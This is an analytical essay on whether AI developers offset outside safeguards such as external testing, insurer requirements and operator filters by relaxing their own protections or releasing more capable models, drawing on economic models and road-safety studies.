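# Risk compensation by AI developers who rely on outside safeguards

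## Outside safeguards and the question of what developers do in response

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when better protected. In the best-known case, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. The same question arises whenever one party adds a safeguard to an activity that another controls, as when outsiders add protections to an AI model that a company has trained. If the company does less to protect the model because outsiders do more, the model will be less safe than one would expect from the number of protections.

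A developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model. Its internal safeguards are the protections it runs itself: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it, monitoring its use, and deciding whether and how widely to release it. Many people use the model only through an operator, a company that builds a product or service on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, even though another company trained the model.

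An outside layer is any protection that someone other than the developer runs or demands. Three kinds matter most for AI. In external testing, people outside the company examine its model or safety practices. Insurer requirements are conditions an insurer sets before it will cover losses. Operator-run filters screen a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks harmful.

All three exist in some form. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, tests leading models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It has no legal power to demand access, and its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they do not seek to impose requirements on developers. In insurance, a San Francisco startup called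 Harbor raised $10 million in 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor plans to monitor every AI agent that a client company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This would combine a filter and an insurance policy in one product for companies that use AI agents, whether or not they trained the underlying model.

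### The usual arithmetic

Engineers use several protections in a row, a practice called defence in depth, because if the protections fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. If one part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period and an independent backup has the same chance, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to attacks on AI systems, where the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the layers' miss rates if the layers fail independently.

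Suppose a developer's internal safeguards let through 10% of harmful requests, and an operator adds a filter that lets through 10% of the harmful requests that reach it. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, 100 got through before and 10 should get through now.

Suppose the developer then relaxes its own safeguards until they let 30% of requests through, because strict refusals annoy legitimate customers, testing costs money, and the operator's filter seems to be catching most of what matters. The filter works as well as before, but 30 of every 1,000 requests now succeed.

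The offset is the share of an outside layer's expected risk reduction that is lost because the developer changed its behaviour. In the example, the filter should have cut the rate from 10% to 1%, or nine percentage points, but the rate fell only to 3%, or seven points. Two of the nine expected points were lost, so the offset is 2 ÷ 9, or about 22%.

The filter has plainly helped, cutting the remaining risk from 10% to 3%, but anyone who multiplied the original figures would have expected 1%. Total protection, the share of potential harm that all the layers stop together after everyone has adjusted, has risen from 90% to 97% instead of 99%. The offset is useful for judging whether the filter was worth its cost, but deciding whether the model is safe enough to release requires the remaining risk of 3%.

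Relaxing internal safeguards also increases the risk if the outside safeguard goes away. In the example, a developer that had relaxed to letting through 30% of harmful requests would, after losing the filter, let through three times as many as before the filter existed. Access for outside testers can also be interrupted. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. The example's figures don't apply to testing, but a developer that had cut its own testing because the institute was doing some would have been exposed in the same way.

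### Four kinds of response

Writers on AI often treat several different responses to outside safeguards as one. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents, raises the worry that developers will be tempted to try less hard to prevent an agent's mistakes if those mistakes are easy to undo. It calls this moral hazard and equates it with what safety engineers call risk compensation. The worry is reasonable, but the two terms mean different things, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

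Crowding out means that the developer spends less on its own safeguards because someone else has added one, as in the move from 10% to 30%. It doesn't require ignorance or bad faith. Even a developer that paid for every harm its model caused might decide that money spent catching requests the operator would catch anyway could do more good elsewhere.

Risk compensation in the narrow sense means that the developer releases a more capable model, or makes a model more widely available, because it is better protected. The developer's own safeguards may stay the same. Suppose the developer's safeguards and the operator's filter each still let through 10% of harmful requests, but the developer now feels able to open the model to far more people, and harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Together the two safeguards block 99% of harmful requests, but 100 still get through, as many as before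 the filter was added. When use or capability changes, an offset calculated from percentages alone will miss the effect, so the calculation has to count harm.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a version of this that they call the dangerous valley. A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. A very safe system does little damage. A system in the middle range is safe enough that the developer, who bears only part of the possible harm, gains from releasing it, but too dangerous for its release to be good for everyone else. A safety improvement that moves a system into that range raises the risk to the public.

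*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a related point with the example of a rock climber who uses chalk for safety. If she is going to fall anyway, the chalk only means that she falls from higher up. The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is inevitable. The example shows how protection can make a failure worse more than it shows a change in behaviour, because better grip takes the climber higher without any decision on her part.

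Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost and cannot fully observe the care taken. Crowding out requires neither condition. If an insurer could see everything a developer did, it could charge for every lapse, and moral hazard would largely vanish. In Tsoy's main model of the AI supply chain, the developer bears none of the direct cost of accidents, because only the companies that use its AI suffer losses when the AI misbehaves. Moral hazard can also affect people outside the contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of kidnap insurance, which may make the insured person a more attractive target because kidnappers expect a larger ransom. By the same reasoning, an operator's insurance policy could affect the care taken by a developer that never signed it, though this extends the original idea and no one has measured the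 effect.

Loafing is the loss of effort that occurs when several people share a responsibility and each assumes that another will handle it. It can happen without any deliberate calculation. Psychologists call it the bystander effect, and the political scientist Scott Sagan brought it into the study of security. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. He called loafing "social shirking" and listed two other dangers. Managers who feel well guarded may take on riskier work, which he called "overcompensation", and any added guard could be a traitor.

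Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation in which managers hire guards until security reaches the level they want. Loafing made each guard less effective, so managers needed many more of them. Overcompensation left more dangerous facilities to protect. Neither reduced security on its own. Only the growing chance of infiltration made the system backfire, and loafing then made the damage worse.

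These results are less reassuring than they look. Ghaffarzadegan assumed, without measuring it, that a force 20% larger than necessary works at 70% of its normal effectiveness per guard, which gives it 1.2 × 0.7, or 84%, of the strength of a correctly sized force. Managers in the simulation overcame this by continuing to hire guards, but that remedy isn't available when an AI model has only one developer and one outside tester.

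### Technical and behavioural dependence

Multiplying miss rates assumes that layers fail independently, which real layers seldom do. Downer cites the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A number too large for the guidance computer made it shut down and hand control to its backup, which was identical and shut down milliseconds later. AI safeguards can share flaws in the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours using many safety techniques over trusting a single one, so it examines how far the techniques share failure modes. If a developer and an operator built their filters on the same model, a request worded to fool one might well fool the other.

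Under technical dependence, safeguards miss some of the same cases, so multiplying their miss rates understates how much gets through, even if each rate is correct. If two layers each miss the same 10%, 10% still gets through and the second layer adds no protection.

With behavioural dependence, the two layers may use different methods and have no weakness in common, and it is still correct to multiply their miss rates (30% times 10% is 3%). But one of those rates is out of date, because the developer knows about the outside layer and adjusts to it.

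The usual remedy for technical dependence is variety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an architecture for keeping AI agents within the law, would divide the safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. This helps against shared flaws but does not address behavioural dependence. Spreading safeguards across organisations may even create behavioural dependence, because a developer can rely on a safeguard that someone else runs. An engineer can find shared flaws in an afternoon by sending the same harmful requests through both layers and seeing which ones get past both. Detecting behavioural dependence requires knowing what the developer was doing before the outside layer was added and what it would have done without it.

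People can also link separate parts by accident. Downer mentions a three-engine Lockheed airliner on which the same maintenance staff had refitted all three engines' oil lines without the necessary seals. The engines were mechanically separate, but their shared maintenance made them dependent. A developer's response to an outside safeguard can also create a dependence through people's actions, even if nobody makes a mistake.

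### How large the effect can be, and in which direction

The offset can be zero, partial, complete or more than complete. It can also be negative, which means the outside layer led the developer to do more. The table extends the example. In every row, 100 harmful requests got through before the outside filter existed.

| What happens | Harmful requests | Developer lets through | Filter lets through | Requests that succeed | Offset |
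|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer changes nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| Developer relaxes | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 30 | 22% |
| Developer drops its safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| Developer widens release | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| Filter is weak and developer relaxes | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 150 | 200% |
| Developer tightens | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 | −6% |

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic behind them sets a limit on the offset. If the number and danger of the requests stay the same, a developer that relaxes its safeguards can push the offset above 100% only if the outside filter lets through a larger share of harmful requests than the developer's own safeguards used to. A strong outside filter therefore gives some protection against crowding out, but not against a wider or more ambitious release, where the offset has no such limit.

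An offset of zero is quite possible. The developer may not know what operators have installed, or a law or contract may prevent it from changing its own safeguards. It may also have already been releasing models as fast as it could, in which case safety worries were not slowing it down and extra protection would not speed it up.

Formal models of the AI market do not settle whether developers respond to outside safeguards by doing more or less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety rule on the companies that adapt a model, with no rule for the company that created it, can leave the product less safe than no rule would. Tsoy found no backfire in a model with several competing firms and a different account of what safety costs, although that model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Both results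 are predictions, and they differ because the models make different assumptions.

How a developer responds to outside safeguards depends largely on whether they are substitutes for its own safeguards or complements to them. In economics, two safeguards are substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. Engineers use these words differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, describes layers of defence as "complementary, not substitutable", meaning that each covers gaps in the others and a designer should not leave any out. This is advice about what to build, not a prediction of what a company will pay for once somebody else has built part of it. Two filters that catch the same requests are substitutes in the economic sense, even if an engineer would strongly recommend having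 both.

External testing is the outside safeguard most likely to complement developers' own safety work, because it produces information as well as protection. A developer that learns of a flaw has a reason to assign its own staff to work on it. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors for this reason, to correct developers' false sense of security. Some direct evidence of this effect in AI comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reports that testing by the UK institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Those repairs added to internal work, but they do not show whether the developers had searched less thoroughly beforehand because they expected the institutes to do the searching.

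## How an outside layer changes the effort a developer finds worthwhile

Economists usually assume that a company spends more on safety as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of its own losses. An outside layer leads the developer to stop sooner, because the layer would catch some of the harm that the developer's next dollar used to prevent.

A small model makes this exact. One developer chooses how much effort, x, to put into its internal safeguards, and takes the strength of one outside layer as given. The developer's safeguards let through a share p(x) of potential harm, which falls as effort rises. The outside layer lets through a share q of whatever reaches it, so total risk, the share of potential harm that gets past both, is q × p(x). L is the loss the developer itself would bear if nothing stopped any of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its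 reputation. The developer chooses x to minimise

cost of x + L × q × p(x).

An extra unit of effort saves the developer L × q times the resulting fall in p. If q drops from 1 (no outside layer) to 0.1, each unit of internal effort saves a tenth as much but costs the same. As long as L and p(x) stay the same, the developer has no reason to increase effort and some reason to reduce it, by an amount that depends on what effort costs.

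### Constant costs, rising costs and all-or-nothing safeguards

Suppose L is 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and p = e^(-x), so each unit cuts what gets through by about 63%. The developer adds effort until the next small step costs as much as it saves. That happens when 100 × q × e^(-x) = 1, which makes the total risk 1%. With no outside layer (q = 1), this takes about 4.6 units of effort.

Now an operator adds a filter that lets through a tenth of what reaches it. The developer still stops adding effort when total risk is 1%, but it gets there with only 2.3 units, and its own safeguards let through 10% instead of 1%. If its effort had stayed the same, total risk would have fallen to 0.1%, so the reduced effort offsets 100% of the filter's benefit.

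The offset is complete because the value of the next unit of effort depends only on how much risk remains, regardless of who removed the rest. A stronger filter also leaves total risk unchanged until it lets through less than 1%, when the developer has no effort left to withdraw. With a filter that lets through 0.5%, the developer does nothing and total risk is 0.5%. The offset is still about 50%, because the old safeguards and the new filter together would have brought risk down to 0.005%.

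Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, found the same one-for-one reduction in effort among people who share responsibility for a computer system. In his total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and each unit one person contributes leads the other to contribute one less. If they choose at the same time, whoever gains most from reliability relative to the cost of effort does all the work. Tsoy also adds efforts together. In his model, the efforts are the safety training data that a developer and an operator each collect, and the developer's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the operator's product.

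Varian also shows that risk depends on who chooses their effort first. Suppose that a developer would lose 100 from failures and an operator 50, and that effort costs each of them 1 per unit. If they choose simultaneously, the developer makes all the effort and risk is 1%. If the developer goes first and the operator can see its choice, the developer can make no effort and leave the operator to protect itself. The operator has less to lose, so it stops when risk reaches 2%. The developer then expects to lose 2, instead of the 5.6 it would bear by spending 4.6 on effort and still expecting to lose 1. For the highest security, Varian recommends that the party with less at stake commit first. In AI the order is usually the opposite, since operators build on models that developers have already trained.

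Constant costs are a strong assumption, because a company's first safety tests are likely to be cheap and productive, and later ones slower and more expensive. Suppose instead that x units of effort cost x²/2 in total, so that each further unit costs more than the last, with everything else unchanged. Without a filter, the developer chooses 3.39 units and total risk is 3.39%. With a filter that lets through a tenth, it chooses 1.75 units and risk falls to 1.75%, whereas unchanged effort would have brought it to 0.34%. The offset is about 46%. It is smaller than under constant costs because the developer cuts its most expensive effort first and soon reaches effort cheap enough to keep.

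A standard model of computer security gives a similar answer. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In one version, the chance that an attack succeeds is v/(αz + 1), where z is spending, α measures how much protection a dollar buys, and v is the chance of success if the firm spends nothing. An outside layer can be treated as lowering v, although Gordon and Loeb used v to describe differences between sets of information. In one of their examples, the potential loss is $400,000 and α = 0.00001. With these figures, a firm facing attacks that would otherwise always succeed spends $100,000 and halves the chance of a breach. If an outside layer stopped half of the attacks, the firm would spend about $41,000. The chance of a breach would fall from 50% to 35%, instead of to the 25% it would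 reach if the firm still spent $100,000, so the offset is 41%.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the kinds of protection they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect with no extra spending. An outside layer that halves that expected loss also halves this limit. They excluded catastrophic losses, for which their assumption that a firm cares only about averages is unrealistic, so the result is little help in judging the worst things an AI model might do.

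A safeguard may also be all-or-nothing. Suppose the developer, still with L = 100, can buy only one safeguard, which costs 10 and cuts what gets through from 30% to 10%. Without an outside layer, the safeguard prevents a loss of 20, so the developer buys it and total risk is 10%. An outside layer that stops 60% of what reaches it reduces that saving to 8, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer drops the safeguard, and total risk becomes 30% × 40%, or 12%. The developer's expected cost falls from 20 to 12, but risk rises, and the offset is 133%.

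In this example, a weaker outside layer would have done more good, because the developer would have kept its own safeguard if the layer stopped less than half of what reached it. A layer that stopped more than two-thirds would have made up for the loss of that safeguard. Between those points, adding the outside layer makes the model less safe than it was before.

### When outside layers encourage internal effort

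All these results depend on the assumptions that L is fixed and that harm must get past both layers, which together make the layers substitutes in the economic sense. Relaxing either assumption can make them complements.

The return on effort depends on L × q, so an outside layer encourages effort if it raises L by a larger factor than it lowers q. With constant costs, total risk settles at 1/L whatever q is, so a filter that stops 90% of harm leaves risk at 1%. A testing body that stops no harm, but publicises failures so widely that L rises tenfold, cuts risk to 0.1%. An insurer that pays for losses lowers L, which discourages effort unless the insurer charges more when care lapses.

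Outsiders can also make internal safeguards more effective. In *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*, Immordino and Pagano (2008) modelled managers who may falsify accounts, and even bribe auditors, to keep a business running when its shareholders would do better to close it. Shareholders decide how much to spend on auditing. They spend less when the law limits what managers can take from the company, because they have less to fear, but more when the law punishes dishonest auditing more severely, because audits are then harder to corrupt and so worth more.

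Stronger legal protection for shareholders first makes auditing worthwhile and then gradually makes it unnecessary. Where protection is very poor, managers would bribe any auditor, so hiring one is pointless. For AI, an operator's filter resembles the law that limits the damage directly, and an outside examiner who checks whether a developer's own tests are sound resembles the law that keeps auditors honest. The comparison is imperfect because shareholders in the model want managers watched, while a developer's owners and managers may both gain from a quick release. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers themselves have said external review helps strengthen their internal evaluation.

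Some protections are complements because a single failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose a developer and a cloud company each hold a copy of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. The developer can again spend 10 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of losing its own copy from 30% to 10%. If the cloud company is 90% likely to lose its copy, the safeguard reduces the chance of a theft only from 93% to 91%. That is worth 2 to a developer with 100 at stake, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If the cloud company improves its security and cuts its own chance of a loss to 10%, the same safeguard reduces the chance of a theft from 37% to 19%. That is worth 18 to the developer, so it buys the safeguard. The cloud company's improvement alone lowers the risk from 93% to 37%, and the developer's response lowers it further to 19%.

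Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named two general rules for how individual contributions combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest contribution sets the protection everyone gets, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest contribution counts. He found that people underprovide a shared good much less under the weakest-link rule, and more under the best-shot rule, than in the ordinary case where contributions add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicted.

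In Varian's weakest-link model, protection depends on whichever party makes less effort. Each party therefore matches the other's effort, up to the most it would ever find worthwhile, because anything beyond the other's level is wasted. An outside party that raises its effort can lead the developer to raise its own, and one that cuts back can have the opposite effect. Both may also settle at a low level because neither gains by raising its effort alone. If they take turns, the first can safely choose the highest level that both find worthwhile, because it knows the second will match it.

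The same outside organisation could therefore have opposite effects on a developer's effort, depending on the organisation's task. If external testers search for the same flaws as the developer's own staff, and one discovery is enough, the situation is close to the best-shot case and the developer has reason to leave the search to the testers. If a release is safe only when the developer has fixed every flaw the testers find, safety depends on both testing and fixing, so more of one makes the other more valuable.

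An outside layer can also lead a developer to start investing in protection. In Gordon and Loeb's second version, protecting something extremely vulnerable is so expensive that a firm doesn't try. With the same loss and the same α as before, a firm spends nothing when attacks would succeed more than about 70% of the time. If an outside layer cut that chance from 80% to 40%, the firm would spend about $42,000 by their formula, and the chance of a breach would fall further, to 27%, for an offset of −32%. A developer that had given up on stopping determined attackers might respond the same way, though nobody has established which version describes AI safeguards better.

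### Releasing something more capable

The same method works for risk compensation in the narrow sense. A model with a single AI lab isolates this effect by assuming that the lab does no safety work of its own.

Outsiders supply an amount of safety work, S, and the lab chooses a level of capability, C, which can also stand for how widely it releases the system. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, called survival, is e^(-C/S). More capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes any given capability less dangerous. If the system proves safe, the lab's utility is C + k. After a catastrophe it is zero. The constant k is therefore what the lab thinks life without the system is worth, compared with a catastrophe. The lab maximises

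(C + k) × e^(-C/S).

Each small increase in capability raises the lab's utility, if all goes well, by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. The lab stops adding capability when these rates are equal, so it chooses C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is below k.

If k = 0, the lab regards life without its system as no better than a catastrophe. It then sets capability C equal to safety work S, and survival is e^(-1), or 37%, however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the lab to raise C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. If the lab had kept C at 1, survival would have risen to 78%. The increase in capability therefore offsets about 178% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that the extra safety work would otherwise have produced.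 Extra safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without its system worse than a catastrophe.

Doubling safety work lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk. The lab isn't making a mistake by its own standards if it then increases capability so much that survival becomes less likely. People often respond to a price cut in a similar way, buying so much more of the cheaper product that they have less to spend on other things.

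The result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. Real systems cost money to build and run, and beyond some point extra capability or wider release brings the lab no further gain. The table sets k = 1 and compares a lab that always gains from more capability with one that gains nothing from raising capability above 3.

| Safety work S | Capability with no ceiling | Survival | Capability with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
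|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With a ceiling, survival first falls and then recovers. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the earliest ones, few people would have flown and few would have died. Safer aircraft made mass travel possible, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight far safer without making pilots or airlines much more reckless.

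The ceiling also provides the main objection to applying the model to AI today. If a lab is already building the most capable system it can and releasing it as widely as it can, safety worries aren't holding it back. Outside safety work then reduces risk without leading the lab to take more. Labs might always behave this way, in which case this kind of risk compensation would never arise.

Labs whose systems are neither very capable nor very dangerous have little reason for restraint, so compensation should be weak while that remains true. As the benefits and risks of these systems both become enormous, labs have more reason to hold back, so there is more restraint for safety work to undo. The model is therefore more worrying as a forecast than as a description of labs that feel no danger. Its exact percentages come from a formula chosen for convenience and shouldn't be applied to any real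 company.

The argument also depends on what kind of safety work outsiders do. A technique that makes a powerful system safer raises S, whereas a test that shows a lab its system is more dangerous than it believed corrects the lab's estimate of the risk without changing S, and so gives the lab a reason to choose less capability. If much outside work consists of tests like this, compensation is less of a problem even where labs are restrained, though tests that reassure a lab could still encourage a bolder release. Better shared knowledge of the risks also helps because the greatest danger may come from whichever lab is least worried.

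### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to build more capable systems. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a safety-performance trade-off model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each company can accept more risk in return for a more capable system, which helps it beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough lets every company have the same performance with less danger, but each also has a reason to use the gain to increase performance, and competition can erode the whole safety benefit.

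As in the single-lab model, companies that have reached the performance limit are an exception. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies pay little attention to safety, because such companies are already at the limit. Companies that are somewhat careful can become less so, and then only a large improvement is sure to make the outcome safer. The web app ignores the possibility that safer methods encourage research that raises the performance limit.

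The two models differ on how often safety work should backfire. In the single-lab model without a ceiling, safety work backfires whenever the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. In the safety-performance model, an improvement raises total risk only if it helps equally at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The claim that compensation reduces safety gains is therefore better supported than the claim that it reverses them.

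States, like companies, can respond to added safety by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a risky technology. It finds that when neither state is using the riskiest versions, efforts to make those versions safer would be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

Other models let competitors cut safety spending directly. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) have rivals divide their budgets between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). With more firms in the race, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the arrival of AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Once the number of firms passes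 a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects winning to leave it worse off. When safety competes with speed for the same budget, crowding out and risk compensation become hard to separate, because a firm can put whatever an outside layer lets it save on safety into going faster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. An outside layer that lowered the shared risk far enough could therefore remove their reason to go slowly.

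All these models assume that competitors notice the level of risk and respond to it, but an experiment suggests that people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going rather than on how risky the unsafe option was or their general attitude to risk. If developers behaved like that, an outside layer would not make them bolder, and those who were behind would cut corners on safety with or without it. However, the participants were playing a simplified game and had much less to lose than a company.

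### Who bears the harm

An offset is harmless when the party making the choice bears all the costs and understands them. In the example of the all-or-nothing safeguard, suppose that the developer's loss of 100 is the whole of the potential harm. When the outside layer is added and the developer drops its own safeguard, risk rises from 10% to 12%, but the developer saves the 10 that the safeguard cost, so expected losses plus spending fall from 20 to 12. Keeping the safeguard would have cut the risk to 4%, but at a higher total of 14. A driver on an empty road who uses better brakes to arrive sooner makes a similar trade. Whoever paid for the outside layer may still feel cheated, since the payment saved the developer money instead of reducing risk.

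The same choice is harmful if most of the damage falls on others. Suppose the potential harm is 1,000, of which the developer bears 100. Its decision is the same as before, because it ignores the other 900. Dropping the safeguard raises everyone's combined losses from 110 to 120, whereas keeping it would have cut them to 50. Guest and colleagues' dangerous valley, in which extra safety makes a risky release worthwhile for the developer alone, has the same cause. In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, Hoy and Polborn (2014) analysed safety technology that everyone must use. They found that whether people end up better off depends on whether the technology makes individuals want to do more of an activity, and on whether each person's activity helps others or harms them, as an AI release that endangers bystanders does.

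An outside layer can't reduce a developer's effort by much if the developer was already doing little to prevent a harm, as may be the case when it bears little of that harm. In the constant-cost example, a developer with less than 1 at stake makes no effort at all, so the outside layer keeps its full effect. Guest and colleagues give related advice to governments and charities that fund work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They advise putting public money into reducing the large-scale risks that companies neglect, because work that mainly makes AI more useful might only replace what companies would have done themselves. A more capable release can still cancel the outside layer's benefit, even if the developer never made any effort to prevent that harm.

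Making the developer pay for harm to others brings its choices closer to what is best for everyone. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, a fine equal to the other parties' losses, charged to whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, leads to the right amount of effort. With constant costs and a total harm of 1,000, a fine that raised the developer's stake from 100 to 1,000 would cut risk from 1% to 0.1%. An outside layer would still reduce internal effort, but the saving would no longer come at others' expense. In the weakest-link case, both parties have to take care, and fully compensating the other party would remove its reason to do so. Varian therefore recommends a legal standard of care under which a party pays only if it falls short.

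A fine doesn't help if the developer misjudges the outside layer. Suppose the constant-cost developer believes that an operator's filter lets through 10% of harm, but it actually lets through 50%. The developer cuts its effort to 2.3 units, at which its own safeguards let through 10%. Total risk is then 5%, five times the risk without the filter. Even a developer that bears the whole loss is worse off, because its expected cost rises from 5.6 to 7.3.

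## What happened when safeguards were added for drivers, consumers and inspectors

Every model in the previous section assumes that people notice a new safeguard and adjust to it. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly on roads, where governments have required many safety devices and have counted deaths for decades. Road data give a sense of how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost when people respond to it, and of how easily a researcher can mistake something else for a response. They can't show how an AI developer would behave.

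### Safer cars and the people outside them

American safety rules for new cars date from 1966. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, carmakers in those years had to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman's 1975 study compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules, and found no overall reduction in deaths, an offset of about 100%. Fewer car occupants died than estimated, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become bolder.

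The size of the offset depends on how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose engineers predicted that the devices would save 10,000 lives a year, and 50,000 people die in a year when the rules are in force. If 50,000 would have died without them, the rules saved no lives. If 60,000 would have died, the devices saved as many lives as predicted and the offset is zero. Peltzman estimated deaths without the rules from past trends and from economic and other variables, which is a weak basis for telling these two cases apart.

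Robertson (1977) noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset in similar data in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset. Peltzman later said in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He added that his critics accept the idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size.

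Pedestrians offer a better test, because a seat belt does not directly protect them. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise when more drivers buckle up. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first state belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at different times, which made it possible to compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one.

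Cohen and Einav also corrected for a bias in earlier research. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11. Higher belt use cut deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Without the correction, Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of risk compensation.

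Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 46% to 73% fewer than the federal estimate of 5,536. The pedestrian test does not support blaming careless driving for the gap. The federal estimate may simply have been too high, or the people whom a law persuades to wear belts may differ from those who already wore them. An outside safeguard for AI could fall short of its forecast for the same reasons.

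Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis with data up to 2019. Primary enforcement was associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not change. When larger states were given more weight, however, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement in three of four versions. People outside cars made up only about 5,000 of roughly 40,000 annual deaths in the period Cohen and Einav studied, so a small change in driving could easily go undetected.

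Studies of individual drivers have found more compensation than the state data show. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes an experiment in which drivers went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when wearing a belt. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual motorists to study airbags and antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices, and the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. This is the strongest evidence for a large offset in ordinary driving, although failing to detect a benefit doesn't show that there was none.

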